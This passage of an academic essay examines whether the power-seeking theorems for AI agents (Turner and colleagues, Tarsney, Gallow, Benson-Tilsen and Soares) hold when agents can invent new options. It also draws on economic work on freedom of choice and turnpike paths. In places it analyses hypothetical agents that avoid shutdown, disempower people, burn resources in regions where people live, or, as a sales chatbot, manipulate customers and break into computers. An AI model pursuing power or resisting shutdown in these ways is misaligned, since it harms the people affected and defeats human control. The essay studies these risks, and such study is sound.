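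Basing rewards on features is the best answer to the problem of the missing reward. If the agent's goal gives weight to food, an unlisted windmill has a reward as soon as it grinds grain. But the number of final states may then be a poor guide to which road wins. Suppose one village offers a unit of food and the other a unit of warmth, and the agent gives one of these a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1. If all three inventions supply one unit of food, the roads tie when food has the higher weight, and road A wins when warmth does. Road B never wins, although it has twice as many final states.

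Now suppose the windmill supplies two units of food and the kiln two units of warmth. Road B is best under both orders of the weights, but the permutation argument does not show this, because relabelling food and warmth changes only the kind of good supplied, not the amount.

An invention may also have a feature that no earlier state had. The list of weights then has no entry for it, so the original gap reappears among the features. How an agent could revise its goals after such a change of concepts is a separate problem.

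### Matching futures that nobody has listed

A partial list of the larger branch's futures can be enough to show that it contains a copy of the smaller branch, since discovering more futures there doesn't remove the copy. The list for the smaller branch must be complete. A modeller can provide a complete list for a single shutdown state, but not for a workshop whose products are unknown.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can prevent an exact match. Suppose the agent has one attempt at an invention, which succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it idle in the workshop. Road B then offers one certain outcome and three gambles, while road A offers two certain outcomes. Permutations change which state has which reward, but not the probabilities, so neither road contains a copy of the other and the theorem does not apply. The problem disappears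 if the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, because early failures do not affect an average over unlimited time.

Inventions may also connect the branches. If the agent can dig a tunnel from the workshop to the valley, the two roads no longer lead to separate sets of final states, as the theorem requires. But an agent on road B can now reach everything that road A offers and more, so road B is at least as good for every goal, and there is no need to count the goals that favor each road. Defining power by inclusion, including inclusion of lotteries, avoids the count in this way, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also finds this limit in rankings by power.

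### Inventions without end

A modeller who does not know where to end the list of final states might make it infinite. Suppose the valley and the workshop each lead to infinitely many final states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Swapping each valley state with the workshop state of the same number turns either set into the other. Each road's set of final states therefore contains a copy of the other's, so neither road can lose the vote.

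Neither road can win by a larger multiple either. The workshop's even-numbered states can be matched with all of the valley's states, and so can its odd-numbered states, so the workshop contains two copies of the valley. The valley likewise contains two copies of the workshop. If we extend the counting rule to infinite orbits, at least twice as many goals favour B as favour A, and at least twice as many favour A as favour B. With finite numbers, both could be true only if every goal were indifferent between A and B, but both can be true here because doubling an infinite number doesn't change it.

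We could try to recover a fraction by counting only part of each list and letting that part grow. If we take two workshop states for every valley state, road B is best under 2/3 of the rankings at every stage. If we take two valley states for every workshop state, the figure is 1/3. By changing the ratio, we can get any fraction between 0 and 1. The order in which inventions arrive might single out one fraction, but that order depends on how quickly each branch produces new things, which the final lists don't show.

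Comparing values does not break the tie. Suppose each reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. With 100 final states in the valley and 200 at the workshop, the expected best rewards are 0.990 and 0.995, although road B is still best with probability 2/3. With infinitely many states on each road, both roads almost surely have rewards arbitrarily close to 1 but none equal to 1, so whatever state the agent settles in, another would have been slightly better. No optimal policy then exists. A finite MDP always has one, and Turner and colleagues rely on that fact.

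The tie occurs only if both lists are infinite. If the valley has two villages and the workshop has infinitely many possible products, some product beats both villages with probability 1.

### Who decides what counts as one state?

The count can also change when nobody builds anything. A modeller who divides each village into "with the door open" and "with the door closed" doubles the number of final states in the valley. Critics of the theorems have objected that the results therefore depend on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, the single state in which a ghost has caught Pac-Man could equally be modelled as a million states that look alike, and most goals would then favour being caught.

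Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. Turner argues that when engineers build an agent, they set the format of its observations, such as camera images or game screens, and of its actions, such as numbers sent to motors. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and action, those formats and the workings of the task determine every state and transition in the MDP. The claim that "game over" is really five googolplex states is therefore about the agent's input format, and for Pac-Man it is false. If it were true, designers could reward each version of "game over" separately, and Turner accepts that optimal agents would then tend to die immediately.

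A critic replied that this only moves the choice to the format. If one gave a Pac-Man agent just three states, for the start, the ghost and living happily ever after, most goals would no longer favour survival. Turner agreed that the format need not be unique, but held that a forecaster should ask which formats engineers will actually use in real machines and which goals are likely under each, rather than rely on imagined formats.

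Turner is right that an observer cannot split states at will, but the account fits an open-ended world badly. A camera with a million pixels and 256 shades can produce 256 to the power of one million images. This finite set already includes a picture of every invention, so no invention would ever add a state. However, a picture of a closed crate doesn't show whether there are tools inside. What the agent sees next therefore depends on more than the current image, so the condition in Turner's argument fails. Nearly all permutations of rewards over images would also distinguish pictures by meaningless specks, much as permutations over arrangements of atoms do.

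Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about goals an agent represents internally, in the concepts it plans with, and not about optimal policies for a reward function. This is more plausible as an account of trained agents, but it weakens the earlier defence, because engineers choose the input format, whereas an agent's planning concepts come from its training and may change when it thinks of something new.

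### A log of every action

A sharper objection comes from adding to the state a log of all the agent's actions so far, which affects nothing else. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph becomes a regular tree, in which every state has the same number of successors.

With two actions at every step, there are 1,024 possible logs after ten steps. Half begin with road A and half with road B, whatever the villages and the workshop offer. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have equal POWER and neither road has a majority, even though the log affects nothing else in the world. Every step in this tree leads to a new state, so reaching new states does not by itself show that an agent has gained options.

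Turner accepts the mathematics and the conclusion that most goals over the enlarged states favour no particular action. Because the log records actions, such goals can reward any sequence of them. The original goals still exist, though. They give the same reward to states that differ only in the log, and they produce the same majorities as before. The overall result is different because the set of goals being counted has changed.

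The critic found it absurd that adding an inert record could make instrumental convergence disappear, and argued that the real world may already keep such a record. A security camera might keep one, and in a deterministic world with reversible laws, the present state preserves nearly all of the past. Turner answered that a camera stops recording an agent's choices once someone destroys the agent, whereas the imagined log keeps recording. The critic replied that someone could shut the robot's body in a box, where it can affect almost nothing, and still record each of its choices.

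Both sides considered giving simpler goals more weight. A goal that depends on n arbitrary logged actions takes about n bits to specify, so most such goals would count for little. This would probably restore much of the original majority, but Turner's theorem on the subject does not prove that it would. The theorem guarantees only that power-seeking goals have at least a certain fraction of the probability of their opposites, and this fraction halves with every bit needed to describe the permutation between them. At 15 bits, it is about 1 in 33,000. The log objection leaves the proofs intact, but it shows that a majority over states means little unless we have reason to think that agents' goals distinguish those states.

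An agent that only outputs text raises the same issue without any artificial log. If its state is the conversation so far, each message creates a new branch, and nothing in the outside world can change which messages it can send. The graph is again a regular tree. The critic imagined a sales chatbot whose goal is to maximise a customer's payments, and argued that it could have reason to manipulate the customer or break into other computers. Turner replied that this is only one goal, and that most goals defined over conversations do not favour such behaviour. If the chatbot's goal concerns money in the world, the model must include the world, where people can interfere with its plans, and this changes its POWER. This reply seems right, but it means that the relevant states depend on what the agent's goals are about as well as on its input and output formats.

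### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the division of states to propose a way of making agents safe. The proposal replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state in Dreamland corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

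The junction leads to the two villages and the workshop's four final states. Suppose we add a road from it to a Dreamland of 1,000 states. Dreamland then contains the state with the highest reward in 1,000/1,006 of the rankings, or 99.4%.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They may accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they may say that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but thinks that defenders who give it must abandon the argument from counting. If agents would treat a thousand states no differently from one, we can infer little from the fact that shutdown is a single state about whether they would avoid it.

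The best reply is to accept the second answer and count only the states that the agent's goals distinguish. An agent that does not care how many sheep it has counted has one option in Dreamland, just as it has one in shutdown. If it distinguishes six other final states, Dreamland is best under only 1/7 of the rankings, so most rankings again favor staying out. An agent whose goals ranked all thousand states separately would probably enter, as the theorem implies, but nobody has much reason to build one.

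This reply preserves the form of the argument, but a defender must now say which differences matter to the agents in question, and the list of states does not contain that information. Likewise, in the workshop, three windmills in different colours may be three new final states without being three new options. The reply also does not address Thorstad's separate objection that real agents do not get their goals by random permutation.

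### The same problem in economics

Economists met this difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) use three axioms to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more. Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and Pattanaik and Xu call it the "naive principle of simply counting" the options.

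Under the axioms, a traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a red bus. Adding walking to both keeps them equal, so a choice between the train and walking offers as much freedom as a choice between the red bus and walking. Walking alone also offers as much freedom as a blue bus alone, and adding the red bus to both keeps those equal too. A choice between a train and a walk therefore offers no more freedom than a choice between two buses that differ only in colour. The third axiom is the doubtful one, because a blue bus adds much less to a red bus than it adds to a train.

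*Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) compares sets of options using a collection of preference orderings that a person might come to have. One set offers greater effective freedom than another if, under every ordering in the collection, it contains an option that beats everything in the other set. Pattanaik and Xu's rule is a special case in which every option has the same value. At the other extreme, only the option the person would choose has any value. The collection of orderings plays the same role as the allowed set of goals in the power-seeking theorems. If no ordering ranks buses differently by colour, a second bus of another colour adds nothing to the traveller's freedom.

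## Which power-seeking results need no count of states?

There is no need to count states when one road gives access to everything another does and more, as the workshop road did once it had a tunnel to the valley. Tarsney bases a general theory of power on this kind of inclusion.

### Sets of lotteries

Tarsney models a situation as a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome, and there are finitely many possible outcomes, but at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each fork it controls, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy therefore produces a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent's power depends on which lotteries it can obtain.

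The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility, tossing a coin when it is indifferent between two branches. Utility depends only on the final outcome, whereas an agent in an MDP adds up rewards along the way. To represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function from a probability distribution with three properties. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how likely a function is, every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, and functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero.

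A branch gives more power *by inclusion* if it offers every lottery that the other branch offers and at least one more. Suppose an agent in a cottage can have a boat or a cart, while an agent in a workshop can have a boat, a cart or a kiln. An agent whose favourite is the kiln goes to the workshop, and any other agent tosses a coin to choose between the two. If no two outcomes tie, the agent goes to the workshop with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

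Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. Whatever the distribution, the agent is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose the branch with more power by inclusion. The proof starts from the fact that extra lotteries cannot lower the best available expected utility, so no agent prefers the smaller set. Because the agent can randomise, the smaller set is convex, so, by a standard theorem of geometry, any lottery outside it is better than everything inside it under some utility function. The lottery remains better under small changes to that function. The functions that strictly favour the larger set therefore have positive volume, and so positive probability.

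Power *by interiority* is a stricter condition. Every lottery on the weaker branch must lie strictly inside the stronger branch's set, where the agent could shift the odds a little in any direction. Suppose the cottage now gives the boat, the cart and the kiln a chance of 1/3 each, whatever the agent does. At the workshop, the agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that values the three at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the cottage and 0.625 from the workshop.

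Under Proposition 2, an agent chooses the branch with more power by interiority with probability 1. Moving a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more would improve its best lottery on the weaker branch, and the improved lottery is available on the stronger branch. The agent will therefore also give something up for power. The agent in the example would accept up to a 20% risk of ending with its worst outcome to reach the workshop.

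Neither proof uses permutations, so Thorstad's objection to permuted goals does not affect these two results. Both proofs would work even for an observer who thought some outcomes were much more likely than others to be the agent's favourite, as long as the observer did not rule out any region of goals.

Tarsney's third relation does use permutations, because it requires only that one set contain a relabelled copy of the other. Its guarantee is weaker. Suppose one branch gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the other offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch contains a relabelled copy of the first and an extra lottery. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second branch if it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no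 more likely to take the second branch than the first.

### Pairs that nobody can rank

Inclusion leaves many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no finer measure can rank every pair and still predict what agents choose.

The proof uses two branches. On the first, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, and on the second, it can promote one outcome, making it three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, an agent that assigns utility 1 to three of them and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the promotion. An agent that wants only one of the four gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the promotion. One observer could put nearly all the probability on agents that are easy to please, and another could put it on agents that are hard to please, without either treating any outcome differently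 from the rest. The first observer should expect the agent to choose the veto and the second should expect it to choose the promotion, so no ranking of the two branches is right for both.

POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has supplied a distribution over goals. Checking whether one state's set of lotteries contains the other's leaves some pairs unranked, and inventions will tend to add more such pairs. For example, if one state leads to a windmill and the other to a steam engine, neither state's set contains the other's.

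### Adding a windmill

Tarsney, like Turner and colleagues, fixes the set of outcomes at the start. Suppose we add a windmill to the boat, the cart and the kiln. An agent at the workshop can build it with certainty, while an agent in the cottage cannot build it.

The workshop's lotteries still include all of the cottage's after the windmill is added. Each old lottery becomes one in which the windmill has probability zero, and the workshop still offers all of them. Proposition 1 therefore applies to the four outcomes just as it did to the three, and would apply again if a fifth were added. The observer doesn't need to know what the inventions are or how many there will be, but does need to know that the old lotteries will remain available and that the cottage has no inventions of its own.

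Interiority fails because the cottage's lotteries give a windmill zero probability. For one of them to lie strictly inside the workshop's set, an agent at the workshop would have to be able to shift its odds in every direction, including towards a lower chance of a windmill, which is impossible. The cottage's lotteries therefore lie on the boundary of any set that contains them, however much the workshop offers. The same is true for any branch that cannot produce the new outcome.

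The proof of Proposition 2 now fails for an agent that values the boat, the cart and the kiln at 1 and the windmill at 0. This agent already gets 1 in the cottage, which no shift of probability could improve, so it tosses a coin to choose between the cottage and the workshop. Suppose the observer is nearly certain that the agent dislikes exactly one of the four outcomes but has no idea which. If the agent dislikes the windmill, it is indifferent. In the other three cases it goes to the workshop, where it can be sure to avoid what it dislikes. The probability that it goes to the workshop therefore falls from 1 to about 7/8.

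How much this matters depends on what else the workshop offers. Here it also gives more control over the three old outcomes, so only agents that value all three equally can be indifferent. An observer who assigns zero probability to such exact ties can still predict with certainty that the agent will choose the workshop. But if the invention is the workshop's only advantage, every agent that would not use the invention is indifferent, and there may be many such agents. In that case, only the weaker tendency of Proposition 1 holds.

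Survival is an important case. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one the world produces without it. Tarsney argues, with some idealisation, that a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives more power by inclusion. It typically gives more power by interiority too, unless the lottery after death lies on the boundary of what the survivor could obtain. That lottery always lies on the boundary if the agent can make something that nobody else ever would.

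The framework can handle any finite number of inventions in this way. If the inventions never end, the space of utility functions has infinitely many dimensions and no ordinary notion of volume, so Tarsney's second condition loses its meaning. Even then, no agent does worse with the larger set.

### Absolute power over which outcomes?

Tarsney thinks the results are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No agent can do better than absolute power, so the unranked pairs matter less. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change.

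But "any outcome" means any outcome in the fixed set. In 1800, a ruler who could bring about every outcome anyone had thought of still could not have had an infection treated with penicillin. Suppose a ruler can bring about n old outcomes but none of k new ones, and each agent wants exactly one outcome, with all n + k equally likely. Then a fraction k/(n + k) of agents would gain nothing from holding the ruler's position, which is half of them when k = n.

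The argument from smoothness does not help here, because an agent that wants only penicillin gets nothing from complete control over everything else. If new outcomes keep becoming possible, absolute power would have to include the ability to produce each of them, and no finite tree describes that ability. The comparative claim still holds, because the ruler has more power by inclusion than anyone who can reach only some of the old outcomes.

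### Inventions that take options away

All of this assumes that the old lotteries stay available, which is most plausible for pure knowledge. Tarsney points out that an agent that learns something for free keeps the same actions as before, so it can ignore what it has learned and obtain its old lottery. This is true of a recipe for a windmill as long as nobody else reads it.

Building the windmill does not, because it uses up timber that could have become a boat. As with the bridge, the opportunity to invent adds options, but inventing something removes some of them. An agent that wants to keep its options open might therefore go to the workshop and then put off building anything.

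Even a small drawback can reverse the prediction. In the example where the kiln was the workshop's only advantage, the agent went to the workshop with probability 2/3, but half of that probability came from indifferent agents choosing at random. If the walk there is slightly unpleasant, all the indifferent agents stay in the cottage and the probability drops to 1/3. New outcomes remove the protection that power by interiority has, where every agent with preferences gains something and will therefore accept a small enough drawback.

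Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives reasons to expect such costs. More options take longer to consider, and having more of them than other people can cause resentment. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. So showing that something would be useful to have doesn't show that an agent will pursue it.

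Lock-in removes options more slowly. A country with no railways can choose any gauge (the distance between the rails). Once it has laid thousands of miles of track and built trains to fit, changing the gauge means replacing much of both, so a budget that would once have paid for any gauge now pays for only the existing one. Building the railway puts distant towns within reach, but it also makes a railway of a different gauge almost impossible to get.

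A rival who copies an invention can immediately remove some of the inventor's options. Suppose a locksmith works out how to open every lock in town, including the one on the strongbox that holds the locksmith's own savings. If the method stays secret, the locksmith has gained options and lost none. But if a thief copies it, the locksmith can no longer choose the lottery in which the savings are safe with probability 1. The new set of lotteries then doesn't contain the old set, and a locksmith who cares only about the savings would have been better off not inventing the method.

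In a decision tree for a single agent, other people appear only as chance events, so the agent's power depends on how they behave. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, which means they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others. An invention that anyone can copy makes this question harder, because it may give both its owner and an opponent new options.

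### Do more options require fewer people?

Gallow asks what instrumental rationality would lead a superintelligent agent to do if its desires were drawn at random. Gallow assigns each of a finite number of possible worlds a random value. The values are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. For any two acts, the agent is then as likely to prefer the first as the second.

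This does not contradict Proposition 1, because Gallow describes outcomes more finely. Each world includes a record of which act the agent chose, so "a boat from the workshop" and "a boat from the cottage" are different worlds. No two acts then share a lottery, so inclusion never ranks them. Gallow defends the finer description by arguing that an agent calculating digits of π might mind being interrupted to take over the world, and we should not assume otherwise. That is reasonable, but treating the two boats as unrelated in value goes too far, since most agents that want a boat want it from either place. Tarsney's result holds to the extent that an agent does not care how it reached an outcome.

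With three or more acts, Gallow does find some biases. If the values follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, where the measure of how little an act A leaves to chance is

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

and P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs A. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. Gallow notes that the results of new technology are often hard to predict, which gives some reason to expect *less* pursuit of it. This bias works against option creation, and other accounts of power-seeking tend to leave it out.

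Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Waiting is better if any later prize beats today's, and with many later prizes, one probably does. This part of the argument therefore needs a count of the prizes.

Gallow gives two reasons to doubt that an agent with this bias would try to disempower people, even though people can switch it off and end all its choices. First, a future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on us. Second, a bias towards acts that allow more choices is not a bias towards making those choices secure. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death, and faces the same decision again each time it survives.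 Every plan with several choices begins by pulling the trigger, and an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will probably choose one of those.

Option creation strengthens the first reason. If other people invent things that the agent would not have thought of, removing those people also removes the futures that their inventions would have opened. However, an agent that could invent everything itself would lose little by removing them, and people can also use up materials it needs. Gallow's argument shows that wanting more options does not imply wanting fewer people, but it does not establish that an agent would leave people alone. That depends on the particular decision the agent faces, and Gallow knows of no natural probability distribution over such decisions.

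### Taking resources from a region one does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) analyzes what an agent with a given goal would do about resources, so it needs neither a count of states nor random goals. Its model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and a fixed rule determines which resources it gets back. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

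Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, a forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for the forest a "cheap lunch" if it never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point produces new ones. Cutting timber with a saw that does not wear out would qualify. Their Theorem 2 implies that if the timber makes possible a better plan for the other regions than the best one without extra resources, and the agent can spare whatever the cutting requires in the meantime, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the forest.

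Theorem 3 allows the agent to care a little about the forest. Suppose the agent's best result elsewhere is worth 5 without the timber and 8 with it. If the state of the forest can change the outcome's value to the agent by at most 2, the agent still takes the timber, because 8 is more than 5 + 2. If it can change that value by 4, the theorem does not determine whether the agent takes the timber.

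Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or use a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region of m bits, and the other regions start with at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it does care about the region, it sets bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. It does not leave the region alone in either case, and the paper asks the reader to imagine people living there.

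Theorem 2 gives a condition on the goal and the environment under which such behaviour follows, but it doesn't establish that most goals lead to it. Inventions can change whether the condition holds. Crude oil under the forest is useless to an agent that can't refine it, so the theorem doesn't imply that this agent will drill. Once the agent can refine oil, the condition may hold. An invention can also spare the forest if it makes the best plan that leaves the forest alone as good as the best plan that uses it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rightly add that abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to spare the forest, because an agent could take both those resources and the forest's.

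The model still fixes a great deal in advance. All its sets are finite, including those of regions, states, actions and resources. It can represent technology only as a predefined resource that unlocks predefined actions, so every invention in it is newly reachable in the sense used earlier. The agent also knows all the rules from the start, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare to being "more or less omniscient".

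They justify the value of resources by saying that resources only increase freedom of action and so "are never detrimental". This is true in their model, where the agent can always leave a resource unused without penalty, and nobody can steal the saw or use it against its owner. It would not hold for the locksmith's discovery, or for any resource that is a burden to guard.

### The turnpike

In economics, the turnpike theorem describes how agents with different final aims can behave alike for most of their lives without any of them seeking power as such. Panek (2022) compares this to driving. We take local roads for a short trip, but for a long one we first get to the motorway (the "turnpike") and stay on it until near the end. Two drivers with different, distant destinations may therefore share most of their route.

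An example economy has two goods, wheat and iron, and two processes. Each process uses one unit of wheat and one of iron, and a period later the first yields four units of wheat and the second four units of iron. Running both processes equally doubles both stocks each period, the fastest growth possible with the goods in constant proportion.

Suppose two planners each start with one unit of wheat and one of iron and have ten periods. One wants to end with as much wheat as possible, the other with as much iron as possible. If the first planner makes only wheat in the first period, it has four units of wheat, no iron, and no way to produce anything more. Its best plan is to run both processes equally for nine periods, which gives 512 units of each good, and then use everything to make 2,048 units of wheat. The second planner does the same for nine periods and makes iron in the tenth. An observer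 could therefore predict what both planners do in the first nine periods without knowing which good either wanted.

Radner (1973, first published in 1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved a general version for economies with any finite number of goods. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the path of fastest balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit does not depend on the path's length. As the horizon grows, planners with different aims therefore spend a larger share of their time doing nearly the same thing.

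One of the two conditions Radner names as most restrictive is that balanced growth must be the only direction that breaks even at the prices that support it. The wheat and iron economy violates this condition because every mix of its two processes breaks even, but its planners still keep to the turnpike. The condition is therefore sufficient rather than necessary.

The other condition, which matters more for power-seeking, is that the planner's preferences must be homogeneous. Roughly, this means that multiplying all the final stocks by the same number never changes how the planner ranks them, so no quantity is ever enough. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to build up stocks, because doing so would only delay the delivery. The theorem therefore covers agents that have distant deadlines and always want more.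 These are arguably the agents to worry about, but the theorem gives no reason to think that most agents are like that.

The turnpike result also assumes a fixed list of goods, a fixed set of processes that turn some goods into others, and that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. An invention can change the turnpike, which is the fastest growth path. Suppose someone discovers a third process that triples all stocks each period but needs a little charcoal to start. Charcoal has no use in the old economy, so a planner on the old turnpike will not have made any. If making it takes wood that the planner has cleared to grow wheat, the planner cannot start the new process. The fastest growth path for a given list of processes can therefore leave a planner poorly placed to use a process that is not on the list.

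Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, examined what remains of the turnpike theorem when production possibilities change over time. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about how inputs can replace one another, long efficient paths still stay close to each other most of the time, but the path they follow is hard to compute. An observer could then expect planners with different aims to act alike without being able to predict what they would do. This result requires the planners to face the same changing possibilities. If only one of them has thought of the charcoal process, their paths may diverge in the first period because of a difference in knowledge rather than aims.

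## How can an agent value options it cannot yet list?

A planner who doubts that the charcoal process would work can still weigh it by multiplying a small probability by a large gain. This is impossible if the planner has never thought of the process, because the planner has then assigned it no probability. Even assigning it a probability of zero would require the process to be in the planner's model.

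A Bayesian agent responds to evidence by dropping the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest, so ordinary learning can shrink its list of possibilities but never add to it. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By that standard, the people who chose to build Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice, the effect of burning coal on the climate. Someone who knows about a risk but forgets it when deciding also counts as unaware of it.

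An agent can, however, know that its list is incomplete. It can then ask whether looking for the missing entries is worth the trouble.

### An action for looking

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds this question to an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, only some of which the agent knows. In every state, the agent can also play a special action called *explore*, which, like thinking in chess, leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it had.

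The discovery probability D(j, t, s) is the chance that exploring in state s reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and t − 1 tries have failed. The chance rises with t for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, since each failure leaves less surface to check. It stays constant for someone testing settings at random. It falls for someone looking for a proof, who increasingly suspects there is none.

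Halpern and colleagues ask when the agent can learn to play near-optimally. This means that its average reward comes as close as we like to the best that a fully aware agent could achieve, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. They assume that discovery is never harder when more actions are missing, so the critical case is a single missing action. If D doesn't depend on the state, the probability of still not having found that action after t tries is

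$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-D(1,k)\big)\;\le\; e^{-\sum_{k=1}^{t}D(1,k)}$$

If the sum of the discovery chances grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero and the agent almost surely finds the action eventually. If the sum stays finite and no single try is certain to succeed, the product never falls below some positive number, and no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play.

If each try has a 1 in 10 chance of success, the probability that all t tries fail is 0.9 to the power t. It is below 10% after 22 tries and below 1% after 44. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter, where engineers can divide the range of control settings into a finite number of combinations and test them at random.

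Now suppose the chance of success on try t shrinks quickly, as 1/(t + 1)², so that the first three tries succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The probability that the first t tries all fail is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is about 0.545 after ten tries and always stays above 1/2. However long the agent searches, it is more likely than not to find nothing, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would give.

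A chance of success that shrinks more slowly, as 1/(t + 1) on try t, is still enough. The probability that the first t tries all fail is then also 1/(t + 1), so the agent needs 99 tries to be 99% sure of success. The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum of these chances grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries, as it does here, the time needed is polynomial in the relevant quantities. If it grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm, the time can be exponential.

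One of their examples is closer to open-ended invention. An agent faces an unknown number of undiscovered actions, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on. This time discovery is harder when more actions are missing: with j missing, the chance of finding one on try t is D = 1/(t + j). If 900 are missing, the agent has a 90% chance of finding nothing in 100 tries, so it learns little from failing about whether many actions remain or none. If it knows an upper limit on the number of actions, it can search long enough to be nearly sure of finding them all, but without one it may settle for a tiny fraction of the available value.

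These theorems concern what an agent can be sure of learning. They don't settle whether it should search, since an even chance of finding a windmill may be well worth a few days' work. The theorems also use average reward over unlimited time as the measure of performance, so a search of any finite length does not lower the agent's score. Finally, they assume that the modeller has a complete list, so the agent's discoveries are new to the agent but not unlistable.

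### Advice from someone who knows more

In that model, actions are the only things the agent discovers by exploring. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) let an agent add variables with an expert's help. A state in a factored MDP is a combination of variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the agent has an umbrella. An agent that doesn't know about umbrellas can't observe whether it has one.

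The agent discovers actions and variables it was unaware of in three ways. If it has performed badly enough for long enough, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step, and that action may be new to it. The expert may also recommend conflicting actions at different times in what looks to the agent like the same state, and the agent then asks which variable differed. Finally, the agent may receive different rewards in states it cannot tell apart, and it then asks which variable it is missing.

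The agent's past records contain no values for the new variable, so Innes and Lascarides discard the raw counts but use the agent's old conclusions as its new starting beliefs. Suppose the agent gave a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that only rain determines whether it gets wet, and the new variable is umbrellas. In their tests, 10% of the old probability goes to a version of the hypothesis that includes the new variable, so the agent would now give 0.54 to rain alone and 0.06 to rain together with umbrellas. The agent does not change its estimates of how good each state is until it has evidence that the new variable matters.

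The method was tested on two standard problems. In the first, a robot fetches coffee for its owner. The problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, but the robot starts out aware only of whether its owner has coffee and of how to move. The second is a factory with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, where the agent starts with one variable and four actions. In both, the agent converged on optimal behaviour faster than a version that discarded what it had learned each time it made a discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never discovered that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough without one.

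The tests show that an agent can expand its model without starting again. They provide little evidence about invention, because the expert knows the true MDP and never makes a mistake. They also avoid the valuation problem, because the environment gives a reward for every state, whether or not the agent has the concepts to describe it.

### Keeping options open without saying why

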